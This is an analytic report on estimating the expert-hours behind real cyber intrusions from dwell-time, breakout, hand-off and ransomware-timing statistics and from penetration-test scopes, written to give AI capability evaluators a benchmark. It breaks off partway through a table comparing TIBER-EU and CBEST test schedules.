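# How many expert-hours lie behind a real cyber intrusion

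## The stages of an intrusion and the difference between time and labor

A cyber intrusion is an unauthorized entry into one organization's computer systems. It starts when an attacker first gets in and ends when the defenders remove the attacker or the attacker leaves. Many intrusions belong to a campaign, a larger operation that includes the preparation, the tools and often many other victims.

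Security companies mostly describe intrusions by elapsed time, such as how many days an attacker went unnoticed or how many minutes the attacker took to reach a second machine. People who assess the dangers of AI systems measure a system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, in hours of skilled human work, so they need to know how many such hours a real intrusion takes. Converting elapsed time into hours of work requires knowing how many people took part and how much of the time they worked, and outsiders seldom know either.

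### From preparation to goal

An intrusion can be divided into five stages. During preparation, the attackers pick a victim, collect what they can about its staff and machines, and build or buy tools. They then gain first access, for instance with a stolen password or a deceptive email. Next they explore, because an attacker who has just reached one employee's laptop usually doesn't know what else is on the network. They spread to other machines and to accounts with wider permissions. Finally, they pursue their goal, which may be to copy files, encrypt them for ransom, break something, or stay and watch.

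The technical literature divides an intrusion into more stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-stage model from the defense company Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The first two stages are preparation, and the next two are first access. Installation means planting software that lasts, and command and control means keeping a channel open to it. Everything after that falls under "actions on objectives", so exploration and spread, which can take up much of the work in a large network, have no stage of their own. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of observed attacker behavior that the paper also uses, lists movement between machines separately.

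Attackers often return to earlier stages, and in a team one person may explore while another is still writing tools. Measures of time also cover different stages. Dwell time, the days between first compromise and detection, leaves out all of the preparation. Breakout time covers only the step from the first machine to another. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI systems on practice networks called cyber ranges, and according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* those exercises begin after the attacker has access. Any figure for hours should specify which stages it covers, because otherwise it can be off by all the hours spent on preparation.

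### Who the attackers are

A lone criminal carries out every stage alone, usually with other people's tools and against whoever turns out to be easy to break into. A ransomware group divides the work among its members and extorts money from its victims. An access broker breaks in and sells the access to someone else, so one intrusion can have two sets of attackers with a gap between them (the hand-off time). A state team works for a government, often against a chosen target and with tools that colleagues built years before.

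*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organization RAND, sorts operations into five classes by people, time and money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reprints the definitions. The last column of the table is calculated from those definitions, taking "several" to mean four and "years" to mean three. The calculation uses an eight-hour day, a 40-hour week and a month of 167 working hours, a figure from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

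| Class of operation | People | Time | Budget | Hours if everyone worked full time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempt | 1 | several days | $1,000 | about 30 |
| Professional, opportunistic | 1 | several weeks | $10,000 | about 160 |
| Cybercrime syndicate | 10 | several months | $1 million | about 6,700 |
| Leading state institution, standard operation | 100 | a year | $10 million | about 200,000 |
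| Top state institution, top priority | 1,000 | years | $1 billion | about 6 million |

Lone criminals belong in the first two rows, well-known ransomware groups in the third, and state teams in the last two. Access brokers don't fit well in any row because they do only the first part of an intrusion. The syndicate row also includes insiders such as disgruntled employees, who have far fewer resources but start with access.

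The last column gives benchmarks of capability, not findings about real intrusions. In RAND's classification, an operation belongs in the third row if it is roughly comparable to what ten experienced professionals could do in several months, whoever actually carried it out. The classes describe operations rather than groups, so a low-priority attack by a capable group belongs in the second row. The budgets are not proportional to the labor. A budget of $10 million for 100 people over a year comes to about $50 an hour, while the syndicate row works out at about $150. The figures are best taken as orders of magnitude that experts found useful for planning defenses. They range from less than a working week to about 3,000 person-years, without accounting for how much of that time the attackers actually worked.

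### Time horizon, and why evaluators want hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, where length is the time a human expert takes. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of most tasks and relies on experts' estimates for others. It then runs the AI system six times on each task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A system with a 50% horizon of four hours should have roughly even odds of completing a similar task that takes an expert four hours.

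The horizon measures difficulty in human labor, not how long the AI system runs. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. AISI also measures difficulty by human time in its own cyber tests, because it considers this more objective than other measures.

Evaluators want a human-hour figure for real attacks because a horizon means little without a comparison to something outside the test. Suppose an AI system has a horizon of eight hours. If a typical ransomware intrusion takes ten expert-hours (an expert-hour is one hour of focused work by one skilled practitioner), the system is close to doing the labor of a whole intrusion, at least on paper. If the intrusion takes a thousand, the system can do only parts of it. A report that attackers went unnoticed for ten days doesn't help with this comparison, because it gives elapsed time rather than hours of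 labor.

METR counts a task as one coherent piece of work that people can't trivially split up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. An intrusion that took 200 expert-hours might contain no single task longer than a day, because much of the work was the same check repeated on one machine after another. The total is therefore an upper limit on the length of the longest task in the intrusion, and possibly well above it.

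On the other hand, attackers' familiarity with the work can make their own hours understate how long the job would be on METR's scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, notes that a horizon always depends on the set of tasks and on the skill and background knowledge of the people METR timed. Those people start each task without prior familiarity, like a new contractor. A criminal who has run the same kind of intrusion fifty times may finish in two hours a job that would take a skilled newcomer a day.

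Some authors use similar terms for other quantities. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, defines a "hacking horizon" by the time a top five-person team would need, so ten hours on that scale may represent up to 50 expert-hours. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, uses "time horizon" itself for an attribute of the attacker, with tiers from under 24 hours to more than six months. Zhang sensibly keeps the size of the organization as a separate attribute, from a cluster of at most four people to an institution of a hundred or more. The time tier can't stand in for labor, because a pair of friends and an intelligence agency can both be in the six-month tier.

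### Two people, three hours each

Suppose two people run an operation against one company from June 1 to June 30, and each works on it for a total of three hours. They spend the rest of the month on other victims or waiting for somebody to open an email.

Calendar time is the span between two events, whether or not anyone was working, and here it is 30 days, or 720 hours. The labor is six expert-hours. Elapsed working time is the number of hours during which at least one attacker was working. It is three hours if the two attackers always worked at the same time and six if they took turns.

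An investigator who found the first and last traces would see a span of 30 days. If the investigator also learned that there were two attackers and assumed that each worked full time, or 167 hours, the estimate would be 334 hours, about 56 times too high. The investigator could not detect this error from the dates alone.

Calendar time isn't a safe upper limit on expert-hours either. Ten experts each working eight hours can do 80 expert-hours of work within 24 hours.

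Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind build this distinction into their framework. They propose that defenders go through an attack stage by stage and assess how demanding each stage has traditionally been for a human attacker, based on four factors. "Time" is how long the stage takes, and "effort" is the human labor it takes, both skilled and unskilled. The other two are the knowledge required and the ability to scale the attack to more targets.

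Time and labor need to be kept separate because they respond to different things. Adding people can shorten a stage without reducing the labor in it, and may even increase the labor because they have to coordinate. Waiting lengthens a stage but adds almost no labor. An AI system that writes a deceptive email in a minute saves an attacker perhaps an hour of labor, but if the victim takes nine days to open it, the stage still lasts nine days. The months spent searching for an unknown flaw in a widely used program, by contrast, consist largely of expert work, so a system that did that work could reduce both time and labor. Time is the relevant measure for a defender who wants to know how long there is to react, while labor is the one needed to compare an attack with a time horizon.

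Effort is harder to measure than time, and the framework's metrics reflect that. For time, Rodriguez and colleagues suggest recording how quickly an AI system, or a person using one, finishes a task compared with a baseline. For effort, they suggest the success rate, which is at best an indirect sign that less labor is needed. To estimate the cost of whole attacks, in an appendix, they ask security experts to estimate the labor directly in human-days.

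### An identity for the hours

The quantities fit together in one line of bookkeeping:

*hours on one victim = people × available working hours × active share + that victim's part of the shared labor*

"People" means skilled practitioners who worked on this victim. This is narrower than DeepMind's "effort", which also includes unskilled labor. "Available working hours" are the hours one full-time person would work over the period, 167 for a month. The active share is the fraction of those hours that the attackers spent on the operation. In the June example, it is 6 ÷ 334, or about 1.8%. Shared labor is work on tools, exploits (methods of using a software flaw) and infrastructure that serves many victims.

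The identity is true by definition and predicts nothing, but it shows what a source leaves out. Public reports on intrusions usually give dates, from which one can calculate the available hours, but the record tends to begin at first access and miss the preparation. The number of people is usually unknown, though an indictment or leaked chat log occasionally reveals it. The active share is almost always unknown. Logs on the victim's machines record some of what the attackers did there, but they miss an afternoon spent reading manuals, and a program that runs all night can be mistaken for hours of human work.

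Errors in the terms multiply along with the terms themselves. If the number of attackers is uncertain by a factor of three and the active share by a factor of ten, the product is uncertain by a factor of 30, even if the dates are exact. RAND's fourth class shows how much the active share can matter. RAND judges that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 operations of that class in a year. If each operation occupied 100 people full time, a single country would need 10,000 specialists for this work alone. If the staff divide their time among several operations, the country needs far fewer specialists, and each victim accounts for far fewer hours than the table suggests.

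Shared labor is usually unobserved too, and there is more than one fair way to assign a share of it to each victim. RAND points out that estimates of an attack's cost often include the cost of developing the capability, such as $500,000 to buy or develop a working Chrome exploit. State actors build such capabilities in advance and use them many times, so the marginal cost of one more attack is much lower than the cost from start to finish.

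The same goes for hours. If the two people in the June example had a tool that took 2,000 expert-hours to build and was used against 100 victims, spreading those hours evenly adds 20 per victim and raises the total from 6 to 26. Attacking one more victim requires no more work on the tool, so that attack takes 6 hours of labor. If the attackers had built the tool for this one company, the total would be 2,006. An evaluator asking whether an AI system could mount the operation from scratch needs the 2,006 figure however many victims there are, because someone has to build the tool before the first attack. The 6-hour figure is the right one for estimating how much labor the system would save a group that already has the tool.

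## Dwell time and breakout time

Mandiant, an incident-response company owned by Google, publishes the median dwell time (the days from first compromise to detection) for its own investigations every year. This is probably the most quoted duration in cybersecurity. Breakout time is much shorter, often minutes. Both measure calendar time. Combined with the number of attackers, each limits how much work they could have done in that time, though some of these limits are too loose to be very useful.

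### Mandiant's record

According to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), median dwell time fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise mainly to long-running espionage and to North Korean IT workers who obtain jobs under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median of 122 days. The longest figure, an average of 393 days, is for cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden way back into a system) that attackers plant on network equipment where ordinary security software can't run. That figure is a mean, so it isn't strictly comparable with the medians.

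Median dwell time can rise because the mix of cases changes. Financially motivated groups fell from 55% of the attacker groups that Mandiant observed in 2024 to 41% in 2025, while espionage groups rose from 8% to 16%. Espionage groups stay longer than financially motivated ones, so this shift alone could have added some days to the median even if no group stayed longer than before. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) offers another explanation, that attackers have become better at evading defenses. Both explanations may be true, but neither implies that attackers put more hours into each victim.

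The median also hides a very wide spread. Zhang reproduces the 2025 distribution from the full M-Trends report:

| Dwell time | Share of intrusions |
|---|---|
| Up to one week | 42% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 27% |
| 6 months to one year | 6% |
| More than one year | 6% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Even if every intrusion lasted only the minimum time for its band, the mean would be about 43 days, three times the median. Intrusions of more than six months, about 12% of cases, would account for roughly three quarters of the total time. So the median describes a typical case fairly well, but multiplying it by the number of intrusions would greatly underestimate the total time attackers spend inside networks.

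### Why dwell time is not labor

Dwell time ends at detection, whether or not the attackers have reached their goal. A spy who copied the important files on the second day and then went unnoticed for another 120 days has the same dwell time as one who worked every day for four months.

Attackers can also keep working after they are detected. *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security company Sophos's annual review of the intrusions it handled, describes a phishing case in which the victim was slow to reset stolen passwords. Nearly a week after the earlier emails, the attacker sent the staff a third wave. Ransomware groups still have to negotiate and carry out their threats after the victim knows about them. In nearly half of the ransomware cases where Sophos confirmed data theft, the stolen data was made public within 19.5 days.

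Dwell time leaves out the preparation before an intrusion, which can be long. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which attackers tried passwords on a company's remote-access accounts, on and off, for nearly a year before one worked. None of that year would count toward dwell time, but it shouldn't be counted as a year of labor either, because a program can try passwords unattended. Attackers who log in with a stolen password may have taken it in a separate incident weeks earlier, or bought it from somebody who did. The work of stealing it would then be part of another victim's record or go unrecorded.

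Dwell time includes days when nobody was working on the intrusion. Sadayappan and colleagues describe a ransomware intrusion in which the attackers broke in several weeks before they installed software to watch an employee's screen. During those weeks they may have been busy elsewhere in the network, working on other victims, or waiting for a convenient moment. In another case, the attackers scheduled a program to run every 12 hours, which could leave traces of activity every day even if nobody was working.

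A North Korean IT worker who holds a job under a false name for 122 days may well work full time throughout, but presumably spends most of those hours on the employer's tasks. Their active share as an intruder could therefore be close to zero. This makes their dwell time a poor guide to the labor in an espionage operation, even though the two median dwell times are equal.

Dwell time also varies with who notices the intrusion. Organizations that detected an intrusion themselves in 2025 did so after a median of about nine days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. When an outsider told them, the median was 25 days, up from 11 the year before. The difference may partly reflect different kinds of attack, but there is no reason to think attackers do nearly three times as much work when an outsider reports the intrusion.

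Ransomware also shortens the dwell-time figures because the attackers often announce themselves. They informed the victim in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, compared with 14% of all its cases. Attackers end the dwell time when they deliver the ransom note, usually once their work inside the network is largely done. Dwell time for ransomware is therefore often close to the time the attackers took to reach their goal. This makes it much more informative than dwell time for espionage, but that information is lost when the two are averaged together.

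### Which intrusions get counted

Dwell-time statistics include only intrusions that someone has discovered. Some intrusions that began in 2025 are presumably still running and will be missing from the data until they are found. If investigators learn to recognize a particular backdoor and then search many networks for it, they can add a batch of very long dwell times to one year's data, even though the break-ins happened in earlier years.

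Discovered cases reach Mandiant only if the victim calls it in, and Sadayappan and colleagues, who draw mainly on Mandiant's ransomware investigations, caution that these are only a sample of such attacks worldwide. Comparing Mandiant with Sophos shows the effect of the sample. Sophos found a median dwell time of three days in 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, about a fifth of Mandiant's figure for a largely overlapping period. The previous edition, Sophos (2025), reported a median of two days for 2024. Organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees accounted for 84% of the newer cases, and those with 250 or fewer accounted for more than half.

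The median dwell time also depends on Sophos' mix of customers. About 69% of the cases came from organizations that pay the company to monitor their networks continuously, and their median was two days. The rest came from organizations that called for help after something had gone wrong, and their median was five days, or six excluding ransomware cases. Signing up more monitoring customers would lower the overall median even if attackers behaved exactly as before.

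Changes in what a company sells can have a similar effect. Cases of business email compromise, in which criminals take over a company's email accounts to commit fraud, increased fourfold in Sophos' data. Sophos suspects this is because it had begun offering investigations by the hour, which let customers afford investigations of smaller incidents. The increase is therefore probably due more to the new pricing than to a rise in crime.

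Even after an investigation, the date of the break-in may be uncertain. Many organizations keep logs for 90 days, which is far too short to cover an intrusion of 393 days. Sophos found some firewalls that kept logs for seven days by default, and a few for only 24 hours. If the earliest surviving evidence dates from after the break-in, the investigator must either leave the starting date open or risk putting it too late. Sophos excluded cases that it couldn't clarify sufficiently. This is reasonable, but it favors intrusions that left good records, which may not be typical.

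M-Trends reports that Mandiant's staff spent more than 500,000 hours investigating incidents in 2025. No comparable figure exists for the attackers' hours.

### How many hours fit into a dwell time

Dwell time can still give a rough ceiling. Suppose one person works eight hours a day, five days a week, from first access until detection. The hours available are

*days × 5/7 × 8*

which comes to 80 hours for a dwell time of 14 days and about 700 for 122 days. If the attacker spends only 5% of that time on this victim, or two hours a week, the totals drop to 4 and 35 hours. The 5% is purely an illustration, because no one has measured the active share across a large set of intrusions.

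| Dwell time | One person, full time | One person, 5% active share | Five people, 5% active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (Sophos, all cases) | 17 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| 14 days (Mandiant, all cases) | 80 hours | 4 hours | 20 hours |
| 122 days (Mandiant, espionage) | 700 hours | 35 hours | 175 hours |
| 393 days (Mandiant, BRICKSTORM, mean) | 2,250 hours | 110 hours | 560 hours |

The full-time column is a ceiling only for one person who keeps office hours. Someone working around the clock for 14 days could do 336 hours, and each extra person could add as many. The weekday nine-to-five schedule is an assumption of convenience, since criminals do work at odd hours. Sophos found that 88% of ransomware deployments took place outside the victim's business hours, which it defines as 8am to 6pm from Monday to Friday. If deployments were spread evenly across the week, 70% would fall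 outside those hours. These are the victim's local hours, however, so a deployment at midnight in Chicago could come during a normal working morning for an attacker in Europe.

A bigger weakness of the table is that it applies the same active share to every row. An attacker who leaves within three days has probably been working hard for much of that time. Sophos thinks that attackers now move about as fast as they can once they are inside, and that far fewer of them just look around. An intruder who stays for a year may do most of the work in the first weeks and then log in occasionally to collect new material. If the active share is 50% in the three-day case and 5% in the 14-day case, the shorter intrusion takes about 9 hours of labor and the longer one takes 4, so a longer dwell time doesn't reliably mean more labor.

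For the same reason, the roughly nine-to-one ratio between espionage and ordinary crime in the table (122 days to 14) doesn't measure relative effort. The ratio of labor may be much higher, because states can use large teams and prepare for months, or lower, if spies spend most of their long stay waiting.

### Breakout time

CrowdStrike (2026), a security company whose software runs on its customers' machines, defines breakout time as the time between initial access and lateral movement to another system. Its average for 2025 was 29 minutes, which covers intrusions by criminals ("eCrime") but not by states. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies that the 2024 average was about 48 minutes and that breakout time fell by about 40%.

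These figures matter to defenders because stopping an attacker on one machine is much easier than removing one from fifty. As measures of labor, they cover only one step of the intrusion. One person working throughout an average breakout would put in about half an hour, and two people would put in a total of about an hour. A person can barely read the screen in 27 seconds, so it is safe to assume that software did nearly all of the work. Somebody had to write or obtain that software and decide what it should do once inside, but they did so before the breakout period began. If the attackers use the same program against hundreds of victims, those hours are spread across all of the intrusions.

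Preparation can shorten a breakout without any automation. An attacker who arrives with a working password for a second machine has little to do before moving there. In 2025, 82% of CrowdStrike's detections involved no malware, as attackers used valid accounts and other trusted routes. Sophos traced 67% of its cases to compromised identities, such as guessed or stolen passwords, and notes that somebody may have stolen the password long before anyone used it. A fast breakout with a bought password may involve about as much work overall as a slow one that begins with a search for passwords, because someone else did part of the work earlier.

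The average also includes only intrusions in which the attacker moved to a second machine. Suppose defenders stop six of ten intrusions on the first machine, and in the other four the attackers spread after 10, 20, 30 and 56 minutes. The average breakout time is 29 minutes. If the defenders improve and also stop the slowest of the four before it spreads, the average falls to 20 minutes, although no attacker has become faster. Some of the real decline could have this cause, since security companies have been trying hard to detect intrusions sooner, but how much is unknown.

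Some intrusions have no breakout time because the attackers never need to spread. Kutscher describes espionage groups that collect passwords and other sensitive data passing through a compromised network device, without moving on to workstations or servers. Such an operation could take a great deal of skilled work, but it would be less likely to have a breakout time the better it went.

Security software can also miss part of an intrusion. SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, reports that CrowdStrike documented attacks in which, over a three-hour window, the intruders touched only one machine with monitoring software and did the rest from machines without it. Depending on which machines the software covers, a breakout may be recorded as starting or ending late, or may not be recorded at all, which leaves it out of the company's average.

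CrowdStrike attributes the acceleration to AI. It reports that attacks by groups that use AI rose by 89% in 2025 and that data theft in one intrusion began within four minutes of first access. The other two companies saw a smaller role for AI that year. Mandiant concluded that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures and that 2025 was not the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Sophos' responders verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker in a year's cases, a deepfake video, though Sophos admits that proving someone used AI to write a phishing email is nearly impossible. A shorter breakout isn't good evidence that AI has taken over the attackers' labor, because ordinary scripts and stolen passwords can also shorten it.

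### Hand-off time

Mandiant found a hand-off from one group to another in 9% of its 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security. Over the same period, the median time to hand-off fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds.

The hand-off became faster because the order of events changed, and the work did not shrink by anything like the same factor. Access brokers used to break in first and then look for a buyer on criminal forums, so the hours before the hand-off were largely the time it took to make a sale. Now they often work with a particular partner and install that partner's preferred software during the initial infection. According to SecurityWeek, the whole exchange can be automatic. The 22 seconds therefore measure the time until the second group has access, and nobody in that group has to be active at that point.

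Mandiant points out that the second group can then use its foothold whenever it likes. Help Net Security gives an example from 2025 in which about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first activity by a person at a keyboard. This interval shows when human work resumed, but it contains no measurable labor because the second group's operators had not yet started.

Pre-installing the software might save the second group some effort and add to the first group's work. The partners also spend time agreeing on the arrangement, but they do that once and can then use it for many victims. We can't infer any of these amounts of work from the hand-off time. It is mainly useful for a labor estimate as a sign that an intrusion may have involved two teams, in which case counting only the people who deployed the ransomware would leave out the others.

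### Time to the directory, the data and encryption

Several companies measure how long attackers take to reach later milestones. In Sophos' cases, attackers first tried to access the victim's Active Directory servers after a median of 3.4 hours, which Sophos describes as 70% faster than in the previous year. These servers manage the accounts and permissions for a whole Windows network, so an attacker who controls them usually controls most of the organization's machines. The median covers only the time until the first attempt, not how long attackers took to succeed.

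Data theft took place about 79 hours after the attack began and only about two hours before detection. The two-hour gap suggests that defenders often notice data leaving the network, or at least what comes directly afterward. It also means that idle time after the theft adds little to dwell time in these cases. It would add far more for a spy who copied everything on the second day and was detected long afterward.

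ReliaQuest (2025) found that attackers in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to move to another machine, just over four hours to steal data and six hours to encrypt it. The 48 minutes match the 2024 average that CrowdStrike's figures imply, but the four hours for data theft are about a twentieth of Sophos' 79 hours. Attackers' skill alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The two companies have different customers, cover different years and may not start the count at the same event.

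Estimates of the time to encryption range from hours to days. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *A ransomware speed record* reports that the fastest ransomware attack the security company Barracuda saw in 2025 took three hours from first compromise to full encryption. Huntress' *2026 Cyber Threat Report* (2026) gives an average of 20 hours for 2025, up from 17. Security Magazine's *Ransomware dwell time hits low of 24 hours* (2023) describes an annual Secureworks study in which attackers deployed ransomware within a day of first access in more than half of the cases.

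Huntress explains the rise from 17 to 20 hours as a strategic choice rather than a loss of speed. Extra tasks, such as the data theft before encryption that its reports list as a common practice, would add labor, while waiting for a better moment would only lengthen the interval. The average alone can't distinguish between the two. The starting point is also uncertain. Huntress' *For Ransomware, Time (to Ransom) is Money*, an earlier study with data going back to late 2023, counts from first access or, failing that, from the first malicious activity the company observed. Huntress warns that the interval will look too short if it can see only the last part of an intrusion.

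*From Bing Search to Ransomware*, by the analysts at The DFIR Report, reconstructs one such interval in detail. The attack began in July 2025, when an IT administrator installed a fake copy of a network-management program. About five hours later, the attackers brought in a second tool and began exploring. They returned the next day, moved through the network and copied out more than 75 gigabytes of data. They encrypted the main part of the network about 44 hours after the first infection, and came back two days later to encrypt another part.

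If the victim learned of the attack from the encryption, the dwell time was 44 hours, which excludes the second visit. The whole operation spanned about four days. The attackers were away for part of the time on either measure. One person who worked eight hours on each of the first three days would have put in 24 hours, but the number of people is unknown. It can't be inferred from the nine accounts the intruders switched among, because one person can use several accounts and people can share them.

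The reconstruction contains some evidence about labor that an average could not provide. The attackers ran the same database search four times. From the traces, the analysts concluded that three of the searches came from interactive sessions, which suggested that someone was checking the results by hand, and that the fourth was automated. With enough evidence of this kind, one could start to estimate labor action by action instead of deriving it from elapsed time.

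The analysts also had data from a second intrusion in the same campaign, which used the same first-stage malware. In that intrusion, the wait before the second tool was 40 minutes instead of five hours. A sevenfold difference at the same step of two such similar intrusions is a good reason not to read much into modest differences between companies' averages, or into a change from 17 to 20 hours.

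### Dwell time as a property of the attacker

Dwell time can be a misleading proxy, as in Zhang's taxonomy of threat actors. The taxonomy's five duration tiers, with boundaries at 24 hours, a week, a month and six months, describe how long an attacker pursues a harmful objective, explicitly including preparation. But Zhang sets the boundaries for cyberattacks using the M-Trends distribution of dwell times, which exclude preparation by definition.

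For physical attacks, Zhang draws on a database of American terrorism cases from 1980 to 2016. Of its 1,360 cases, 272 had usable information about timing. About 5% of the plots took less than a day to plan, one in five took no more than ten days, and 98% ended within three years. These durations cover preparation up to the attack, which is roughly when dwell times start, so putting the two distributions on one scale compares different phases.

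Zhang acknowledges that the two sources measure different phases of an operation, and the taxonomy treats them as relative proxies rather than precise measurements of the same thing. Zhang sensibly explains that digital investigators usually start at first access because earlier work may leave few traces, while a terrorism prosecution produces court records, financial records and witness testimony from which researchers can reconstruct the planning.

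The caveat is fair, but someone who uses dwell time to assign an attacker to a tier can still get the wrong one. The group that tried passwords for nearly a year belongs in the longest tier by Zhang's definition. If the victim had detected it three days after it got in, its dwell time would have put it in the second-shortest tier, along with people who gave up three days after they had the idea.

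Dwell time also depends on the defenders, so it is an awkward way to measure a trait of the attacker. Mandiant's median of 146 days in 2015 would fall in the tier for one to six months, and its median of 14 days in 2025 falls in the tier for one week to one month. Attackers have become quicker in some respects, and many have switched to ransomware, but part of the change is that victims now notice intrusions sooner, which doesn't make attackers less patient. For evaluations, it would be safer to state the intended duration, including preparation, as an assumption and not use the M-Trends figures.

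The tiers are more useful when paired with a team size. Zhang's example of a small criminal group has five members and a duration of one day to one week. If all five worked a full 40-hour week, they could put in 200 expert-hours, or 10 if only 5% of that time were active. An evaluator could at least compare that range with the length of a test's tasks.

### What each interval can bound

Multiplying an interval by the number of people who could have worked during it gives an upper limit on the labor involved, but no lower limit. If 20 hours passed between access and encryption, one person might have worked hard the whole time, or might have typed for half an hour and relied on good scripts. The table shows the most hours one person could have worked in each of the shorter intervals, assuming no breaks.

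| Interval | Figure | Source | Upper limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to hand-off | 22 seconds (median) | Mandiant | Less than 0.01 hours |
| First machine to second | 29 minutes (average) | CrowdStrike | 0.5 hours |
| First access to attempt on directory servers | 3.4 hours (median) | Sophos | 3.4 hours |
| First access to encryption | 20 hours (average) | Huntress | 20 hours |
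| Start of attack to data theft | 79 hours | Sophos | 79 hours, or 26 at eight hours a day |

For ransomware, the time to encryption is the most useful of these measures because it ends when the attackers have reached their goal. If the average is about 20 hours, a crew of three can't have spent more than 60 expert-hours on average on that part of the intrusion, and the true number is probably much lower because the attackers also sleep and work on other victims. The breakout and hand-off times give tighter limits, but they cover such small parts of the intrusion that they are almost no help in estimating the total.

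For the 6,700 hours in RAND's benchmark for a cybercrime syndicate to fit into 20 hours, 335 people would have to work without a break. If a ransomware operation does take that much labor, nearly all of it must be spent outside that interval, on tools, infrastructure, failed attempts, negotiation and other victims.

Espionage has no equivalent of the time to encryption. Spies don't announce when they have finished, and often they haven't finished, since the goal may be to keep collecting for as long as possible. The remaining measure is dwell time, which at the median allows at most about 700 hours per person if everyone keeps office hours. The total also depends on the number of people involved, which is unknown.

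## Penetration tests and red-team engagements as labor budgets

The customer of a paid security test usually knows how many people are working and for how long, which records of real intrusions rarely show. Both are part of the engagement scope, the agreed targets, rules, staff and days for the test. If testers do roughly the same work as attackers, their schedules should roughly indicate how much labor an intrusion takes. This inference has several problems, but few other sources give staff and time together.

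### Scans, penetration tests and red-team tests

A vulnerability scan is an automated check of an organization's machines for known flaws. The human labor is mostly setting up the scan and reading the results, and nobody tests how far an attacker could get by using the flaws.

Penetration testers try to exploit the flaws they find. They usually target specific systems, such as a payment website, and the defenders often know about the test. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets rules for testing banks and other financial firms, describes conventional penetration tests as detailed assessments, often of a single system in isolation.

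In a red-team test, the testers imitate a real attacker pursuing a goal. The test covers the whole organization, including staff and procedures, and most of the defenders don't know about it. The European Commission requires secrecy because security staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual.

A scan is nearly useless for estimating attacker labor. A penetration test can show how long it takes to search particular systems thoroughly, and a red-team test how long it takes to reach a goal unnoticed, which is closer to what an intruder does. The terms aren't always used this way. The Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide* uses "penetration test" for covert, goal-directed tests of whole banks, which are red-team tests as defined here.

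### From a scope to person-days

The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) includes advice on estimating working time from a test's scope. A group of security practitioners started it in 2009, according to its *FAQ*. Pulse Security's *Timeboxed Penetration Testing* notes that PTES has had no meaningful update since about 2012 and doesn't cover modern cloud systems. The scoping advice has probably aged better than the technical parts.

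In PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, the process starts with questions for the customer about how many network addresses there are to test, how many of them face the internet, and how many web applications, login systems and pages there are. If the test includes breaking into buildings, the questions also cover the number of sites, floors and entrances.

These counts are a poor guide to the work unless the testers also know what they are testing. In an example from PTES, a customer pays $100,000 for a test of 100 addresses, or $1,000 each. At that rate, a test of one business-critical application with a single address would cost $1,000, which is far too little.

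There is no formula for converting the counts into days. PTES advises testers to rely on their experience or, if they have little, to reread emails and logs from similar jobs. PentesterLab's *Scoping a pentest* (2017) recommends doing many tests and recording how long they took and whether that was enough. PTES then adds 20% to the estimate for interruptions, such as a network failure or a flaw so serious that several levels of management want to meet about it.

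Suppose a company wants a test of 50 internet-facing addresses, two web applications and an office's wireless network. Based on earlier jobs, the testing firm expects to need three days for the addresses, five for each application and two for the wireless network, a total of 15 person-days. The firm adds 20%, which brings the total to 18, and then three days to write the report, which brings it to 21. At eight hours a day, the company is buying 168 hours of labor, of which the firm expects to spend 120 on testing. Two testers could finish in just over two weeks.

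The rules of engagement, which govern how the testers may work, can change these numbers even if the list of systems stays the same. A customer may allow testing only at night, forbid certain kinds of deceptive email, or want the testers to stop once they have broken into a machine. PTES also recommends a short daily meeting with the customer. Over two weeks, 15-minute meetings would take two testers a combined five hours.

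The budget also depends on the price. PentesterLab warns that customers won't buy a test if the firm allows too much time for it, and that testers will miss things if it allows too little. The firm and the customer agree on an end date in advance, and PTES suggests using any leftover padding for extra work, such as explaining the attack to the customer's security staff or trying again to exploit a difficult flaw. The test in the example would therefore take about 21 person-days whether the systems were easy or hard to break into.

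### Official durations and team sizes

Financial regulators publish much more detailed schedules for red-team tests. UK regulators have used a program called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. TIBER-EU, from the European Central Bank (ECB), is the model for tests required by the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Significant banks must undergo one at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). Regulators call these tests "threat-led" because a separate team first studies which attackers might target the bank and how.

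The table compares the schedule in the ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) with the Bank of England's indicative figures for CBEST.

| Stage | TIBER-EU | CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, scoping and hiring | Up to 6 months | About 6 weeks |
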